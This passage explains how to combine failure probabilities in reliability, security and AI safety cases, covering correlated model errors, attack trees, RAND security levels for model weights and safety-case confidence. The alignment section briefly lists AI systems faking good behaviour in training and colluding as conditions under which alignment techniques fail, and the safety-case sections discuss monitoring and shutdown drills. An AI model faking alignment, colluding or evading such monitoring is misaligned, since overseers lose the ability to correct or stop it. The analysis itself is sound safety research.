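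Two models can share a larger fraction of their errors and still be wrong together less often. Suppose each is wrong 20% of the time and half of each model's errors are shared. Both are then wrong 10% of the time. If two better models are each wrong 5% of the time and share 80% of their errors, both are wrong only 4% of the time. But in the better pair, the second model is less useful as a check on the first, because it is right in only a fifth of the cases where the first is wrong, compared with half in the original pair.

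### Do hard questions explain the agreement?

Good models may make the same mistakes simply because some questions are hard for all of them. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any claim that models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement the researcher expects. Nikhil Garg also worked on Kim and colleagues' study.

The two postcode-reading programs in the earlier example both misread the same postcode 3.25% of the time, rather than the 1% expected if they failed independently, because smudged envelopes were hard for each of them. The higher rate looks excessive only to a researcher who doesn't allow for the smudges.

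Jo and colleagues reanalysed Kim and colleagues' two collections of questions using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. In the collection with four options per question, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. In the other collection, some remained, apparently because models from the same families or developers behaved alike. Goel and colleagues had also checked the effect of difficulty, but they found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and didn't think difficulty explained the trend.

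To allow for difficulty, researchers have to estimate it from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the method will classify the affected questions as hard and the models as independent. For example, when Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models hardly seemed correlated, but adding models from other developers revealed a correlation. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any amount of agreement. They therefore couldn't tell whether the models in the four-option collection were independent after allowing for difficulty, or too similar for the test to show their dependence.

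The number of joint failures matters for safety, whatever the explanation. In the postcode example, the second program is wrong in 32.5% of the cases where the first is wrong, while someone who multiplied the error rates would expect 10%. Discovering that smudged envelopes explain the joint failures doesn't make the second program any better at catching the first one's mistakes. Knight and Leveson wrote in 1986 that in operation "it does not matter why programs fail on the same input".

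The best remedy depends on why two models share errors. If the cause is similar training data, a model from another developer may help. If the questions are hard for all language models, adding more models will help little, and the developer needs another kind of check, such as running the code or asking a human expert. The cause also matters for prediction, because two models that fail together only on hard questions will do so more often if the share of hard questions rises, as it might if an attacker chooses the questions.

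### Alignment techniques

No one has comparable data on alignment techniques, which are methods for making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use an example to show why it matters whether these techniques fail independently. A single technique with a 1% chance of failing leaves a 1% risk. If ten techniques each had a 10% chance of failing and failed independently, the chance of all ten failing would be 1 in 10 billion. If they always failed together, the risk would be 10%, higher than with the single technique. Even if only a tenth of each technique's failures came from a cause shared by all ten, as with the beta factor of 0.1 in the earlier example, the risk would be about 1%, the same as with the single technique.

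Dung and Mai consider seven techniques and seven conditions in which a technique might fail. The table gives their judgments for five of the techniques:

- **Human feedback:** people rate an AI system's answers, and training rewards the answers they prefer.
- **AI feedback:** another AI system does the rating.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable system.
- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
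- **Representation engineering:** developers find and change the activity inside a model that corresponds to concepts such as honesty.

| Might the technique fail if... | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| developers are unwilling to accept extra costs for safety? | No | No | No | Unclear | No |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
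| systems learn early in training to fake good behaviour? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems collude? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| training on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| checking an answer is about as hard as producing it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

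Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share five of the seven weaknesses, so Dung and Mai consider it risky to rely on these three alone. They recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering because the two share only the last weakness.

The other two techniques, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, have fewer weaknesses but would be expensive. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing its own goals. In iterated amplification, people split hard tasks into easier ones for AI helpers, then train a stronger system on the results.

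Dung and Mai based this table on reasoning about how each technique works rather than on measurements, and they call the analysis highly exploratory. Some of their judgments are also unsettled. For example, they write that iterated amplification may be vulnerable to deception and collusion, but they mark it as safe from both in the table.

The table also gives no probabilities, so it can't show how much a shared weakness adds to the risk. Suppose human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training would all fail if AI systems learned early in training to fake good behaviour. If there is a 2% chance that the systems learn this, the chance that all three safeguards fail is at least 2%, however reliable they are otherwise. If the chance is one in a million, the weakness in that same row of the table adds almost nothing to the risk.

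## When is security set by the weakest link?

An attacker looks for the easiest way in, unlike cold weather, which doesn't target the pump most likely to freeze. The weakest-link rule can therefore give the exact level of security against an attacker who chooses well, whereas it gives only an upper limit on confidence when the parts being combined are beliefs.

### One try or several

Suppose a system has three routes in, and an attacker has a 2% chance of succeeding by the first, 5% by the second and 20% by the third. His overall chance depends on what he knows and how often he can try.

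| Attacker | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one route at random | (2% + 5% + 20%) / 3 | 9% |
| Knows the chances and picks the best route | highest of the three | 20% |
| Tries all three, if they are independent | 1 − (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.8) | 25.5% |

The weakest-link rule gives 20%, which is right for an informed attacker with a single try. It overstates the danger from someone who picks a route at random and understates the danger from someone who can try several. The understatement grows with the number of routes. With fifty routes that each have a 2% chance of success, the rule gives 2%, but an attacker who tries them all has a 64% chance if the routes are independent.

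An attacker with only one try also has a 25.5% chance of success if he can find out beforehand which routes will work. The weakest-link rule therefore assumes that he knows each route's odds of working but not whether it will work.

Repeated attempts on the same route may or may not help the attacker. If each attempt on the third route has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 67%. But the 20% may be the defender's estimate of the chance that the route has a flaw. In that case the route works every time or never, and further attempts don't improve his chances.

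The defender's best investment also depends on the attacker. Halving the first route's 2% doesn't change the chance of success for an informed attacker with one try, and lowers the persistent attacker's chance only from 25.5% to 24.8%. Reducing the third route's 20% to 1% cuts the informed attacker's chance to 5%, because the second route is now the weakest. A set of slides from INCOSE, a society of systems engineers, applies this reasoning to the choice of where to spend the next dollar. They compare sites by the difficulty of the easiest attack on each, assuming a successful attack would do the same harm everywhere.

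Suppose instead that the three parts are layers that the attacker has to beat one after another. His chance of success is then 0.02% if the layers are independent, and at most 2% under any dependence, because it can't exceed his chance of beating the strongest layer. The times add up too. If the layers take 2, 5 and 20 weeks to beat, he needs 27 weeks, compared with 2 weeks if each were a separate way in.

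### Attack trees

An attack tree is like a fault tree, but the top event is the attacker's goal. The attacker needs to complete only one branch at an OR node but every branch at an AND node. An analyst looking for the cheapest attack therefore takes the lowest cost at each OR node and adds the costs at each AND node.

*Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021) gives an example in which the attacker needs either step n alone or steps t and p together. Step n takes 1 unit of time, t takes 100 and p takes none, so the fastest attack takes min(1, 100 + 0), or 1 unit. If n, t and p have success chances of 7%, 95% and 1%, the attack most likely to succeed has a chance of max(0.07, 0.95 × 0.01), or 7%.

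Other questions need other pairs of operations. *ATM* (2023), which presents a logic for attack trees, uses such pairs for cost, time, skill and probability.

| Question | At an AND joint | At an OR joint |
|---|---|---|
| What is the lowest cost? | Add | Take the lowest |
| What is the shortest time, with one step after another? | Add | Take the lowest |
| What is the shortest time, with steps done at once? | Take the highest | Take the lowest |
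| What is the least skill needed? | Take the highest | Take the lowest |
| How likely is the likeliest attack to succeed? | Multiply | Take the highest |

Each pair forms what mathematicians call a semiring. For both operations, the order and grouping of the values make no difference, and the AND operation distributes over the OR operation. For costs, this means:

x + min(y, z) = min(x + y, x + z)

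Suppose an attacker must take a step costing 10 and then a step costing either 3 or 7. The analyst can choose the cheaper option for the second step and add it to 10, or she can total the two complete attacks, 13 and 17, and take the smaller. Both methods give 13, so she can work up the tree one node at a time instead of listing every possible attack.

This scheme doesn't give the chance that at least one attack succeeds. Treating attacks that share a step as independent overstates that chance, as it does for cut sets that share parts.

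Shared steps can also make the calculated cost of an attack too high. Suppose an attacker has to complete two branches, and both need the same step, which costs 10. The rest of the first branch costs 3 and the rest of the second costs 4. Adding the branch totals gives 13 + 14, or 27, but the attacker pays for the shared step only once, so the true cost is 17. The error makes the system look more secure than it is. The analyst can avoid it, as with a repeated failure in a fault tree, by listing the minimal sets of steps and counting each step once per set.

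Some measures don't have this problem. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2022) shows that working upward still gives the right answer if the operations are idempotent, meaning that combining a value with itself leaves it unchanged. The higher of 10 and 10 is still 10, so an analyst can work upward to calculate the least skill needed, even when branches share steps.

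Analysts seldom know an attacker's costs exactly. *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (2024) extends the method to costs given as fuzzy numbers, which represent rough values. A single best guess for each cost can overstate what an attacker will pay. Suppose one route costs 10 and another is equally likely to cost 5 or 15. Both cost 10 on average, so the tree gives 10 as the cost of the cheapest attack. But an attacker who knows the real costs can choose the cheaper route, and pays 5 half the time and 10 the other half, which averages 7.5.

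### Who pays for a shared defence?

When several people defend the same system, the combining rule also affects how much each of them spends. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared different ways in which individual contributions add up to a shared benefit. Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the comparison to computer systems and illustrated it with the walls of a city:

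- With total effort, safety depends on the sum of everyone's work, as when all the builders strengthen one wall.
- With the weakest link, it depends on the least anyone does, as when the enemy climbs the wall at its lowest point.
- With the best shot, it depends on the most anyone does, as when there are several walls and only the highest matters.

The best-shot case assumes that a ladder tall enough for the highest wall will get the enemy over all the others. If he needs a new ladder for each wall, his costs add up instead.

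Suppose two firms share a system. If it fails, firm A loses $100,000 and firm B loses $20,000. Each $1,000 of effort cuts the remaining chance of failure by about 63%. With this curve, a firm acting alone stops spending when its expected loss has fallen to $1,000. A therefore wants a 1% chance of failure, while B is content with 5%. Varian's formulas give these results:

| Form of protection | Who pays | Reliability if each firm suits itself | Best reliability for the two together |
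|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | A | 99% | 99.2% |
| Weakest link | Both | 95% | 98.3% |
| Best shot | A | 99% | 99.2% |

Under total effort and best shot, the firm that gains more per dollar spent does all the work and the other free-rides. Under the weakest link, A has no reason to do more than B. The 95% is the best outcome they are likely to reach on their own, but they could settle at any lower level, because if B did less, A would too.

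Varian shows that when owners have different costs, adding more owners makes a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable. A larger group is more likely to include someone who can provide security cheaply, but also someone for whom it is expensive.

Hirshleifer's conclusion sounds like the opposite because he compared what people spend with what would be best for the group. He found that the weakest-link rule reduces the tendency to spend too little, while the best-shot rule makes it worse. Suppose ten firms would each lose $20,000 from a failure. Under total effort they reach 95% reliability, although 99.5% would be best for the group. Under the weakest link they can also reach 95%, which is best for the group because any improvement would require all ten to pay. In experiments, Harrison and Hirshleifer confirmed that people free-ride least under the weakest-link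 rule and most under the best-shot rule.

How individual efforts combine to provide security also affects how the law should assign liability. When security depends on total effort, Varian recommends fining whoever could have reduced the risk at the lowest cost. When it depends on the weakest link, he recommends setting a standard of care for everyone and holding liable only those who fall below it.

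He also considers an attacker who spends money to make the system fail. If, relative to what is at stake, security costs the defender less than attacking costs the attacker, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep him away. If attacking costs relatively less, the defender has to spend as much as possible.

### The high water mark

American government agencies classify their computer systems by the worst harm a breach could do. Under FIPS 199, a 2004 standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency rates the possible harm as low, moderate or high for each of three kinds of loss: secret information gets out, someone alters the information, or people can't use it when they need it. Under FIPS 200, from 2006, the whole system gets the highest of the three ratings, which NIST calls the high water mark.

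One example in FIPS 199 is a power plant's control system. Leaking its sensor readings would do no harm, but false or missing readings could do great harm. The system therefore counts as high-impact, and the agency has to start from the strictest set of security measures.

The high water mark takes the maximum of the harms, whereas the weakest-link rule takes the minimum of the protections. It makes sense to use both if an attacker who gets in anywhere can reach everything, because every entrance then needs enough protection for the most valuable thing inside. NIST defends the high water mark on similar grounds, arguing that one kind of loss usually leads to the others. When it doesn't, the agency pays for protection it doesn't need. The rules for American national security systems keep the three ratings separate.

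The high water mark also does not depend on how much information a system holds. A system that holds ten kinds of information, each rated moderate, is rated moderate even if losing all ten at once would be a disaster.

### RAND's security levels for AI

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers that a system can probably withstand. The weights are the learned numbers that hold a model's abilities, so anyone who steals them can run the model without restrictions.

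| Level | Attackers | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading states, in standard operations | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

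The scale resembles the cheapest-attack calculation, because a system's level depends on the fewest resources an attacker would need to succeed by any route. RAND lists 38 kinds of attack in nine categories and warns that strong protection against one category doesn't protect against the others. Each level also includes every measure from the levels below. If the levels were applied strictly, which RAND doesn't intend, a developer that had taken every level 4 measure except one from level 2 would be at level 1. RAND offers its lists as information for security teams rather than as a standard to comply with.

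A single scale assumes that attackers can be ranked, so that a defence against stronger ones also works against weaker ones. This assumption fits Level 3 poorly, because that level covers both criminal groups and insiders. Insiders have less money and expertise than a criminal group, but they already have access. The measures against the two only partly overlap, so RAND requires both sets.

RAND estimates what attackers can do in a single operation, and notes that the chance of a success rises with the number of attempts. The top states can each carry out more than 100 level 4 operations a year. If ten independent operations targeted a system and each had a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 18%.

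The budgets can also mislead because, as RAND points out, states reuse the tools and infrastructure they build, so another attack costs them much less than the full price. This is the same problem of shared steps, but across many targets instead of within one tree.

Two documents from 2026 build on RAND's levels. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted requirements for level 5 that developers would need to plan years ahead. Much of the draft is about layers of defense. For example, links between sites must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's product shouldn't expose the data. A physical limit on the rate of outgoing data is meant to stop anyone from taking the weights even if other measures fail. At one megabit per second, for instance, copying a terabyte would take about three months, which gives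 the defender time to notice.

The other document, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), is RAND's own follow-up. It applies the five levels to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. It lists 44 kinds of attack and says that no single measure is enough, because separate routes can each lead to a theft. Experts judged several routes feasible even for amateurs, mainly because of mistakes by the defender's own staff.

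Know-how is harder to protect than weights because many people carry it in their heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend compartments, which limit how many people know a whole secret. Suppose 20 people know a secret, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a year. The chance of a leak that year is 18%. If 10 of them know one half and 10 know the other, and neither half is useful alone, the chance that both halves leak is 0.9%. Splitting the secret adds an AND joint, but an attacker who wants the whole secret will go after both groups, so the two leaks may not be independent.

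A developer may reasonably choose different security levels for its weights and its know-how. But stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat suitable protection of the weights as a requirement for protecting the know-how.

### From a formula to expert rankings in CVSS

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates individual software flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes it. Version 3, from 2015, used three of the combining rules in one formula. For a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component, the calculation is:

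1. Multiply four numbers for how easy the flaw is to use. They cover how close the attacker has to be, how difficult the conditions are, what access he needs beforehand and whether he needs someone else's help. Multiply the result by 8.22.
2. Give each of the three kinds of loss in FIPS 199 a value of 0, 0.22 or 0.56. Combine them as 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A), the formula for the chance that at least one of three independent events happens. Multiply the result by 6.42.
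3. Add the two results, cap the total at 10 and round up to one decimal place. If there is no loss, the score is 0.

A flaw with no obstacles to its use scores 7.5 if it causes one of the three kinds of serious loss, 9.1 if it causes two and 9.8 if it causes all three. Under the high water mark, these cases would all get the same rating.

Multiplying the obstacles assumes that each one reduces the ease of attack by the same proportion, whatever the others are. A flaw that scores 9.8 drops to 8.1 if the attack requires difficult conditions, and to 6.8 if it requires physical access. If it requires both, the score is 6.4. Difficult conditions therefore lower the score by 1.7 points on their own, but by only 0.4 when the attack already requires physical access.

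FIRST dropped this formula in version 4, published in 2023. It sorted about 15 million combinations of features into 270 groups and asked experts to compare their severity. A table now gives each group a score, with small adjustments for differences within the group. Two features can therefore count for more or less together than a formula would predict. But the scores depend on the experts' judgment, and users can't derive them from a simple rule.

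Both versions measure how severe a flaw is, not how likely an attacker is to choose it. They also rate flaws one at a time, although an attack may need two flaws together. An organisation that fixes only the highest-scoring flaws could leave a minor one that lets an attacker reach a serious one.

### Threat × vulnerability × consequence

A common formula for terrorism risk multiplies the threat (the chance of an attack), the vulnerability (the chance that an attack succeeds) and the consequence (the loss if it does). RAMCAP, a method for American infrastructure owners, adds resilience and countermeasures to the product, according to CISA, the US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Louis Anthony Cox (2008) objected that the formula ignores correlations between its factors.

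For one specific attack, the formula applies the chain rule and is correct if each factor is conditional on the ones before it. It gives wrong results when the analyst multiplies averages or assumes that the threat will stay the same after the defences change.

| | Target X | Target Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Loss if it succeeds | $50 million | $100 million | $75 million |
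| Expected loss from an attack | $10 million | $60 million | $35 million |

Multiplying the averages gives 40% of $75 million, or $30 million. If the attacker chooses by coin toss, the correct figure is $35 million. The $5 million difference is the covariance between vulnerability and loss, which is positive because the more valuable target is also easier to attack. If the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible, he picks Y, and the expected loss is $60 million.

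Now suppose the city cuts Y's vulnerability from 60% to 5%. An analyst who assumes that the attacker will still choose Y predicts an expected loss of $5 million. If the attacker switches to X, the expected loss is $10 million. If he attacks only when he expects to do at least $15 million of damage, he gives up and the loss is zero. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) describes both errors. Analysts overstate the benefit of a defence if they ignore switching and understate it if they ignore deterrence.

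Cox recommends models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response before choosing a defence. The city's improvement to Y reduced the expected loss there by $55 million. If the city could divide this reduction freely between the targets, it should take $52.5 million off Y and $2.5 million off X. An attack on either target would then have an expected loss of $7.5 million, so the attacker would gain nothing by switching.

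Predicting the response is harder if the attacker knows more than the defender. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine two attack plans, A with a 30% chance of success and B with a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can either protect heavily against one plan, which would save 900,000 of them if the attacker used that plan, or lightly against both, which would save 800,000 whichever plan the attacker used.

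If the attacker knows only these odds, he chooses B, and the defender should protect heavily against B. This saves 540,000 lives on average, compared with 480,000 for light protection against both. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. He uses B if it will, and otherwise tries A. Heavy protection against B still saves 540,000 lives, while light protection now saves:

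(0.6 × 800,000) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000) = 576,000

Light protection against both is now better, even though the defender's own information hasn't changed.

Brown and Cox add that better information for the attacker may reduce the risk, because he won't attack if he learns that neither plan will work. Their figures don't support this. He calls off only attacks that would have failed anyway. His chance of success is 72% whether he researches B alone or both plans, compared with 60% if he researches neither.

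Past attacks can also mislead an analyst about where a system is weakest. In another of their invented examples, type A attacks have succeeded far more often than type B attacks, but the comparison reverses when the analyst separates elite attackers from ordinary ones.

| Attackers | Type A successes | Type B successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
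| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B is easier for both groups, but it looks harder overall only because elite attackers have mostly chosen type A. A defender who sees only the last row would strengthen defences against A, and attackers who then switched to B would succeed about twice as often as before.

### Scores as rough rankings

Defenders of the formula replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show the alternatives would work on real problems. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox answered that analysts can't consider information they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. This is true, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula gives a bad ranking in practice.

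The alternatives also have weaknesses. According to the National Research Council, game-theory models can't yet handle realistically complex problems, and their assumptions about attackers are questionable. The council considered threat, vulnerability and consequence a suitable framework for organising information, but found the Department of Homeland Security's methods too untested to support its decisions, except for natural disasters. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point surveyed more than 60 articles and reports and found that the field generally defines terrorism risk by these three factors.

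Scores can still separate large risks from small ones. Suppose each estimate of the expected loss from an attack could be three times too high or too low. The true figure could then be $20 million for Y, instead of $60 million, and $30 million for X, instead of $10 million, so either target could have the larger expected loss. But a third target with an estimated loss of $1 million would stay below Y, because its true figure could be at most $3 million.

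This comparison leaves out the threat, which depends on the attacker's choice and is the factor most likely to change. The defender can rank targets by vulnerability times consequence and repeat the ranking after each planned improvement. Once the city has reduced Y's expected loss to $5 million, X moves to the top of the list, and an attacker seeking the most damage would then choose X.

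## How should the doubts in a safety case be combined?

A safety case is an argument meant to convince someone, such as a regulator, that a system is safe. The analyst has to combine doubts about the claims in it, often without failure records from which to estimate those doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby designed Assurance 2.0 to make such arguments more rigorous. In their method, the analyst checks the logic before attaching any probabilities.

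### Logic before numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby want each step of the argument to be deductive, so that a claim must be true if its sub-claims are. For example, they divide the claim that a test process is sound into three sub-claims: the testers can tell a right result from a wrong one, their procedure is sound, and they test the actual software. Something else could still spoil the tests, so the analyst adds a side claim that there are no other threats. This side claim needs its own evidence and remains a visible gap in the argument until the analyst has some.

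Evidence also has to separate a claim from its opposite. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest measures such as Kemeny and Oppenheim's, which compares how probable the evidence e is if the claim c is true and if it is false:

(P(e given c) − P(e given not c)) / (P(e given c) + P(e given not c))

Suppose a developer claims that its staff can take an AI system offline within a day. In a drill announced beforehand, they might succeed 95% of the time if the claim is true and 85% of the time if it is false. The measure is 0.1/1.8, or about 0.06. For a surprise drill, the figures might be 90% and 10%, which gives 0.8, so success in that drill is much better evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough judgments to numbers at this stage, because the main benefit comes from asking the question.

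Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt some part of the argument. Barrett and colleagues explain that a claim with an unresolved defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. The team has to refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or accept what remains as a residual doubt. A single unresolved defeater can therefore block the whole case, even if the team assigns high probabilities to other claims.

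### Do the three statements about confidence agree?

Once the argument is sound, Bloomfield and Rushby carry confidence up from the evidence to the top claim. The analyst multiplies the confidence in each sub-claim if the sub-claims are independent, and adds the doubts if a step isn't deductive. Bloomfield and Rushby also call confidence a "weakest link" phenomenon, and conclude that a developer does best with about the same high confidence in every claim.

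The statements are compatible, because the product of the confidences is always at least one minus the sum of the doubts and at most the lowest confidence. But they lead to different conclusions about what to improve. Barrett and colleagues assume, for illustration, 60% confidence that monitoring detects every novel attack within a day, 90% that staff update the safety case in time and 80% that they take the system offline in time. The table shows the effect of raising one of these by ten percentage points.

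| Change | Sum of doubts | Product | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 43.2% | 60% |
| Detection, from 60% to 70% | 40% | 50.4% | 70% |
| Updating, from 90% to 100% | 40% | 48.0% | 60% |
| Taking offline, from 80% to 90% | 40% | 48.6% | 60% |

Only better detection helps under the weakest-link rule, while all three improvements help under the product rule, detection most of all. Adding the doubts gives no reason to prefer any of the three, so it doesn't support the advice to be equally confident in every claim. Under that rule, the developer should remove whichever doubt is easiest to remove.

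The sum of doubts omits any doubt about the step itself, so it suits deductive steps whose sub-claims depend on each other in some unknown way. For dependent sub-claims, Bloomfield and Rushby instead recommend a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each claim is conditional on the claims linked to it. The network is a convenient form of the chain rule, but it can need many inputs. Seven yes-or-no claims have 128 possible combinations, so fully describing how they depend on each other takes 127 probabilities, compared with seven if they were independent. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that experts can seldom supply such figures credibly.

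They also consider rating claims in words instead of numbers, and suggest that 15 to 25 claims rated "high" might combine to "medium". Whether they do depends on what "high" means. If it means 99%, 25 independent claims have a 78% chance of all being true. If it means 95%, the chance is 28%, which few people would call medium.

### Seven components of a claim about cyberattacks

Barrett and colleagues apply the method to an inability argument, in which an AI system is considered safe because it lacks the ability to cause the harm. Their top claim, that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, has two branches. The first is that the system wouldn't give attackers useful help with conventional attacks, even without safeguards. The second is that it poses no risk of novel attacks.

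The second branch can't rely on tests alone, because nobody can test a system for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. The argument therefore adds the claim that the developer can detect a novel attack and take the system offline within seven days. This makes the inability argument depend partly on monitoring. It also leaves a doubt that is hard to assess, because the developer would have to estimate the harm from an unfamiliar attack that monitoring missed.

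The seven-day claim rests on seven components:

- three judgments of how well the evidence supports the claims about detection, updating and taking the system offline;
- three side claims, one for each of those judgments, such as that an emergency drill resembles a real emergency;
- one side claim that the three sub-claims are enough to establish the seven-day claim.

Multiplying the three judgments, at 60%, 90% and 80%, gives 43.2%, and including the four side claims lowers this to about 20%. Adding the doubts instead gives 70 percentage points for the three judgments and more than 100 with the side claims. Subtracting that total from 100 gives a negative number, which Barrett and colleagues round up to zero.

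Zero here means that the seven figures guarantee no confidence in the claim, not that the claim is false. Even if the components depend on each other in the most favourable way, confidence can't exceed 60%. So if a regulator wants 95%, the case fails whichever rule is used.

To reach 95% with equal confidence in all seven components, the developer needs about 99.3% in each:

- by the sum of doubts, 7p − 6 = 0.95, so p = 99.29%;
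- by the product, p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 99.27%.

If confidences are multiplied, a developer needs 99.3% confidence in each of seven components to reach 95% overall. Under the weakest-link rule, 95% in each would be enough. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can reach 99.3% for judgments about future events, and the seven components are only a small part of the whole case. With 50 components, multiplying would require 99.9% in each.

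Only the product assumes independence, although Barrett and colleagues write that both rules do. The developer can therefore use the sum even when the three sub-claims share a budget and a team, but the result may be too low to be useful.

A developer can also raise confidence by claiming less. Barrett and colleagues compare a safety claim to a forecast of sunshine by a forecaster who is wrong one time in twenty. The 95% confidence in the forecast is separate from the forecast itself. A claim that the system can be taken offline within fourteen days would be easier to support than a claim of seven, but the developer would then have to show that the harm a novel attack does in fourteen days is acceptable.

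The inputs may share errors. Barrett and colleagues propose estimating some inputs with a Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives and revises estimates, with language models in place of the experts. This makes the process easier to repeat, but agreement among the models would be weaker evidence than it looks because different language models often make the same mistakes.

### The penalty for thoroughness

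Under both the product and the sum of doubts, every added claim that isn't certain lowers the score. Barrett and colleagues object that a more thorough safety case will then tend to look worse than a careless one. They report that Bloomfield and Rushby address this by letting the analyst raise the result by hand, using a factor f, to reward an argument that takes many small, well-justified steps. The analyst may also override individual results.

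A new claim can be right to include even though it lowers the score, if it accounts for a doubt that was previously ignored. Suppose the claim that a test process is sound rests on three independent sub-claims, each held with 95% confidence. A careful analyst multiplies all three and gets 86%. A careless analyst leaves out the sub-claim that the testers used the actual software, and gets 90%. Her figure is her confidence assuming that they did, so it treats that doubt as zero. The careful analyst's lower figure is therefore the better one and needs no correction.

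The penalty is less fair when an analyst splits one claim into smaller steps without finding any new doubt. If she was 90% confident in the claim, five equal steps should each get about 97.9%, assuming the earlier steps hold. If she instead gives each step 95% because that feels high, the product falls to 77% although she has learned nothing new. But raising it by hand assumes that the original 90% was right and the five new figures were wrong, which she would need to check against the evidence for each step.

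Positive dependence is a third reason for a low score, and here an adjustment has a clear meaning. The right factor is the true chance that all the claims hold, divided by the product of their separate chances. For the three 90% parts that share the weather, it is 78.1/72.9, or 1.07. For claims at 60%, 90% and 80%, the true chance that all three hold must lie between 30% and 60%, so the factor must lie between 0.69 and 1.39. An analyst who multiplied by 1.5 would be more confident in all three claims together than in the weakest one alone.

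A factor that stands for a stated dependence is therefore defensible, though conditional probabilities would express the dependence more openly. A general bonus for thoroughness is not defensible, and it invites abuse because the developer who writes the safety case usually wants to deploy the system. Barrett and colleagues call the adjustments ad hoc and subjective, and propose limiting them or at least requiring a justification for each. According to them, Bloomfield and Rushby would use the probabilities mainly for less critical systems and treat absolute figures with caution.

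### Arguments with several legs

The claims discussed so far need all their sub-claims, but some safety cases support one claim with several separate arguments, known as legs, each meant to establish it alone. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) gives the example of the claim that a system is fit for use, supported by both successful tests and a mathematical verification of the design. If the tests prove worthless, the verification still supports the claim.

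With legs, the doubts multiply instead of adding up. Guiochet and colleagues consider one leg with 50% confidence and another with 75%. The claim loses its support only if both legs fail, so the confidence in it is:

1 − (0.5 × 0.25) = 87.5%

The calculation requires the legs to fail independently. Without that assumption, the chance that both fail is between zero and 25%, so the confidence is between 75% (the confidence in the stronger leg alone) and 100%.

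For instance, tests and verification may share a specification. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the specification is wrong, which would defeat both legs. If the overall doubt is still 50% for the tests and 25% for the verification, the tests must fail 37.5% of the time and the verification 6.25% of the time when the specification is right. The chance that both legs fail is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 × 0.0625, or 21.9%. The combined confidence is 78.1%, only about three points above the 75% from verification alone.

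Guiochet and colleagues treat the other 50% as uncertainty rather than as evidence against the claim, so a 50% leg is an argument that may or may not work. The formula can mislead if an analyst instead means that the claim has a 50% chance of being true after the tests. If she already thought the chance was 50% before the tests, she has learned nothing from them, and adding them to a verification that gives 75% should leave her at 75%.

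Adding a second leg to an argument can reduce confidence in its claim. The software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and David Wright modelled an idealised two-legged argument and found that this can happen even if all the evidence in the second leg supports the claim.

Suppose, using invented figures, that there is an 80% chance that an AI model lacks a dangerous ability, and separately a 5% chance that a fault in the test equipment makes every model score zero. Suppose also that a model with the ability would never score zero on working equipment.

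1. The model scores zero on hard tasks. A model without the ability always does, so the only remaining worry is a capable model on faulty equipment. Confidence that the model lacks the ability rises from 80% to 98.8%.
2. The model also scores zero on easy tasks with the same equipment. A model without the ability would do this only 10% of the time if the equipment worked, so the result suggests that the equipment is faulty. Confidence falls to 92.1%.

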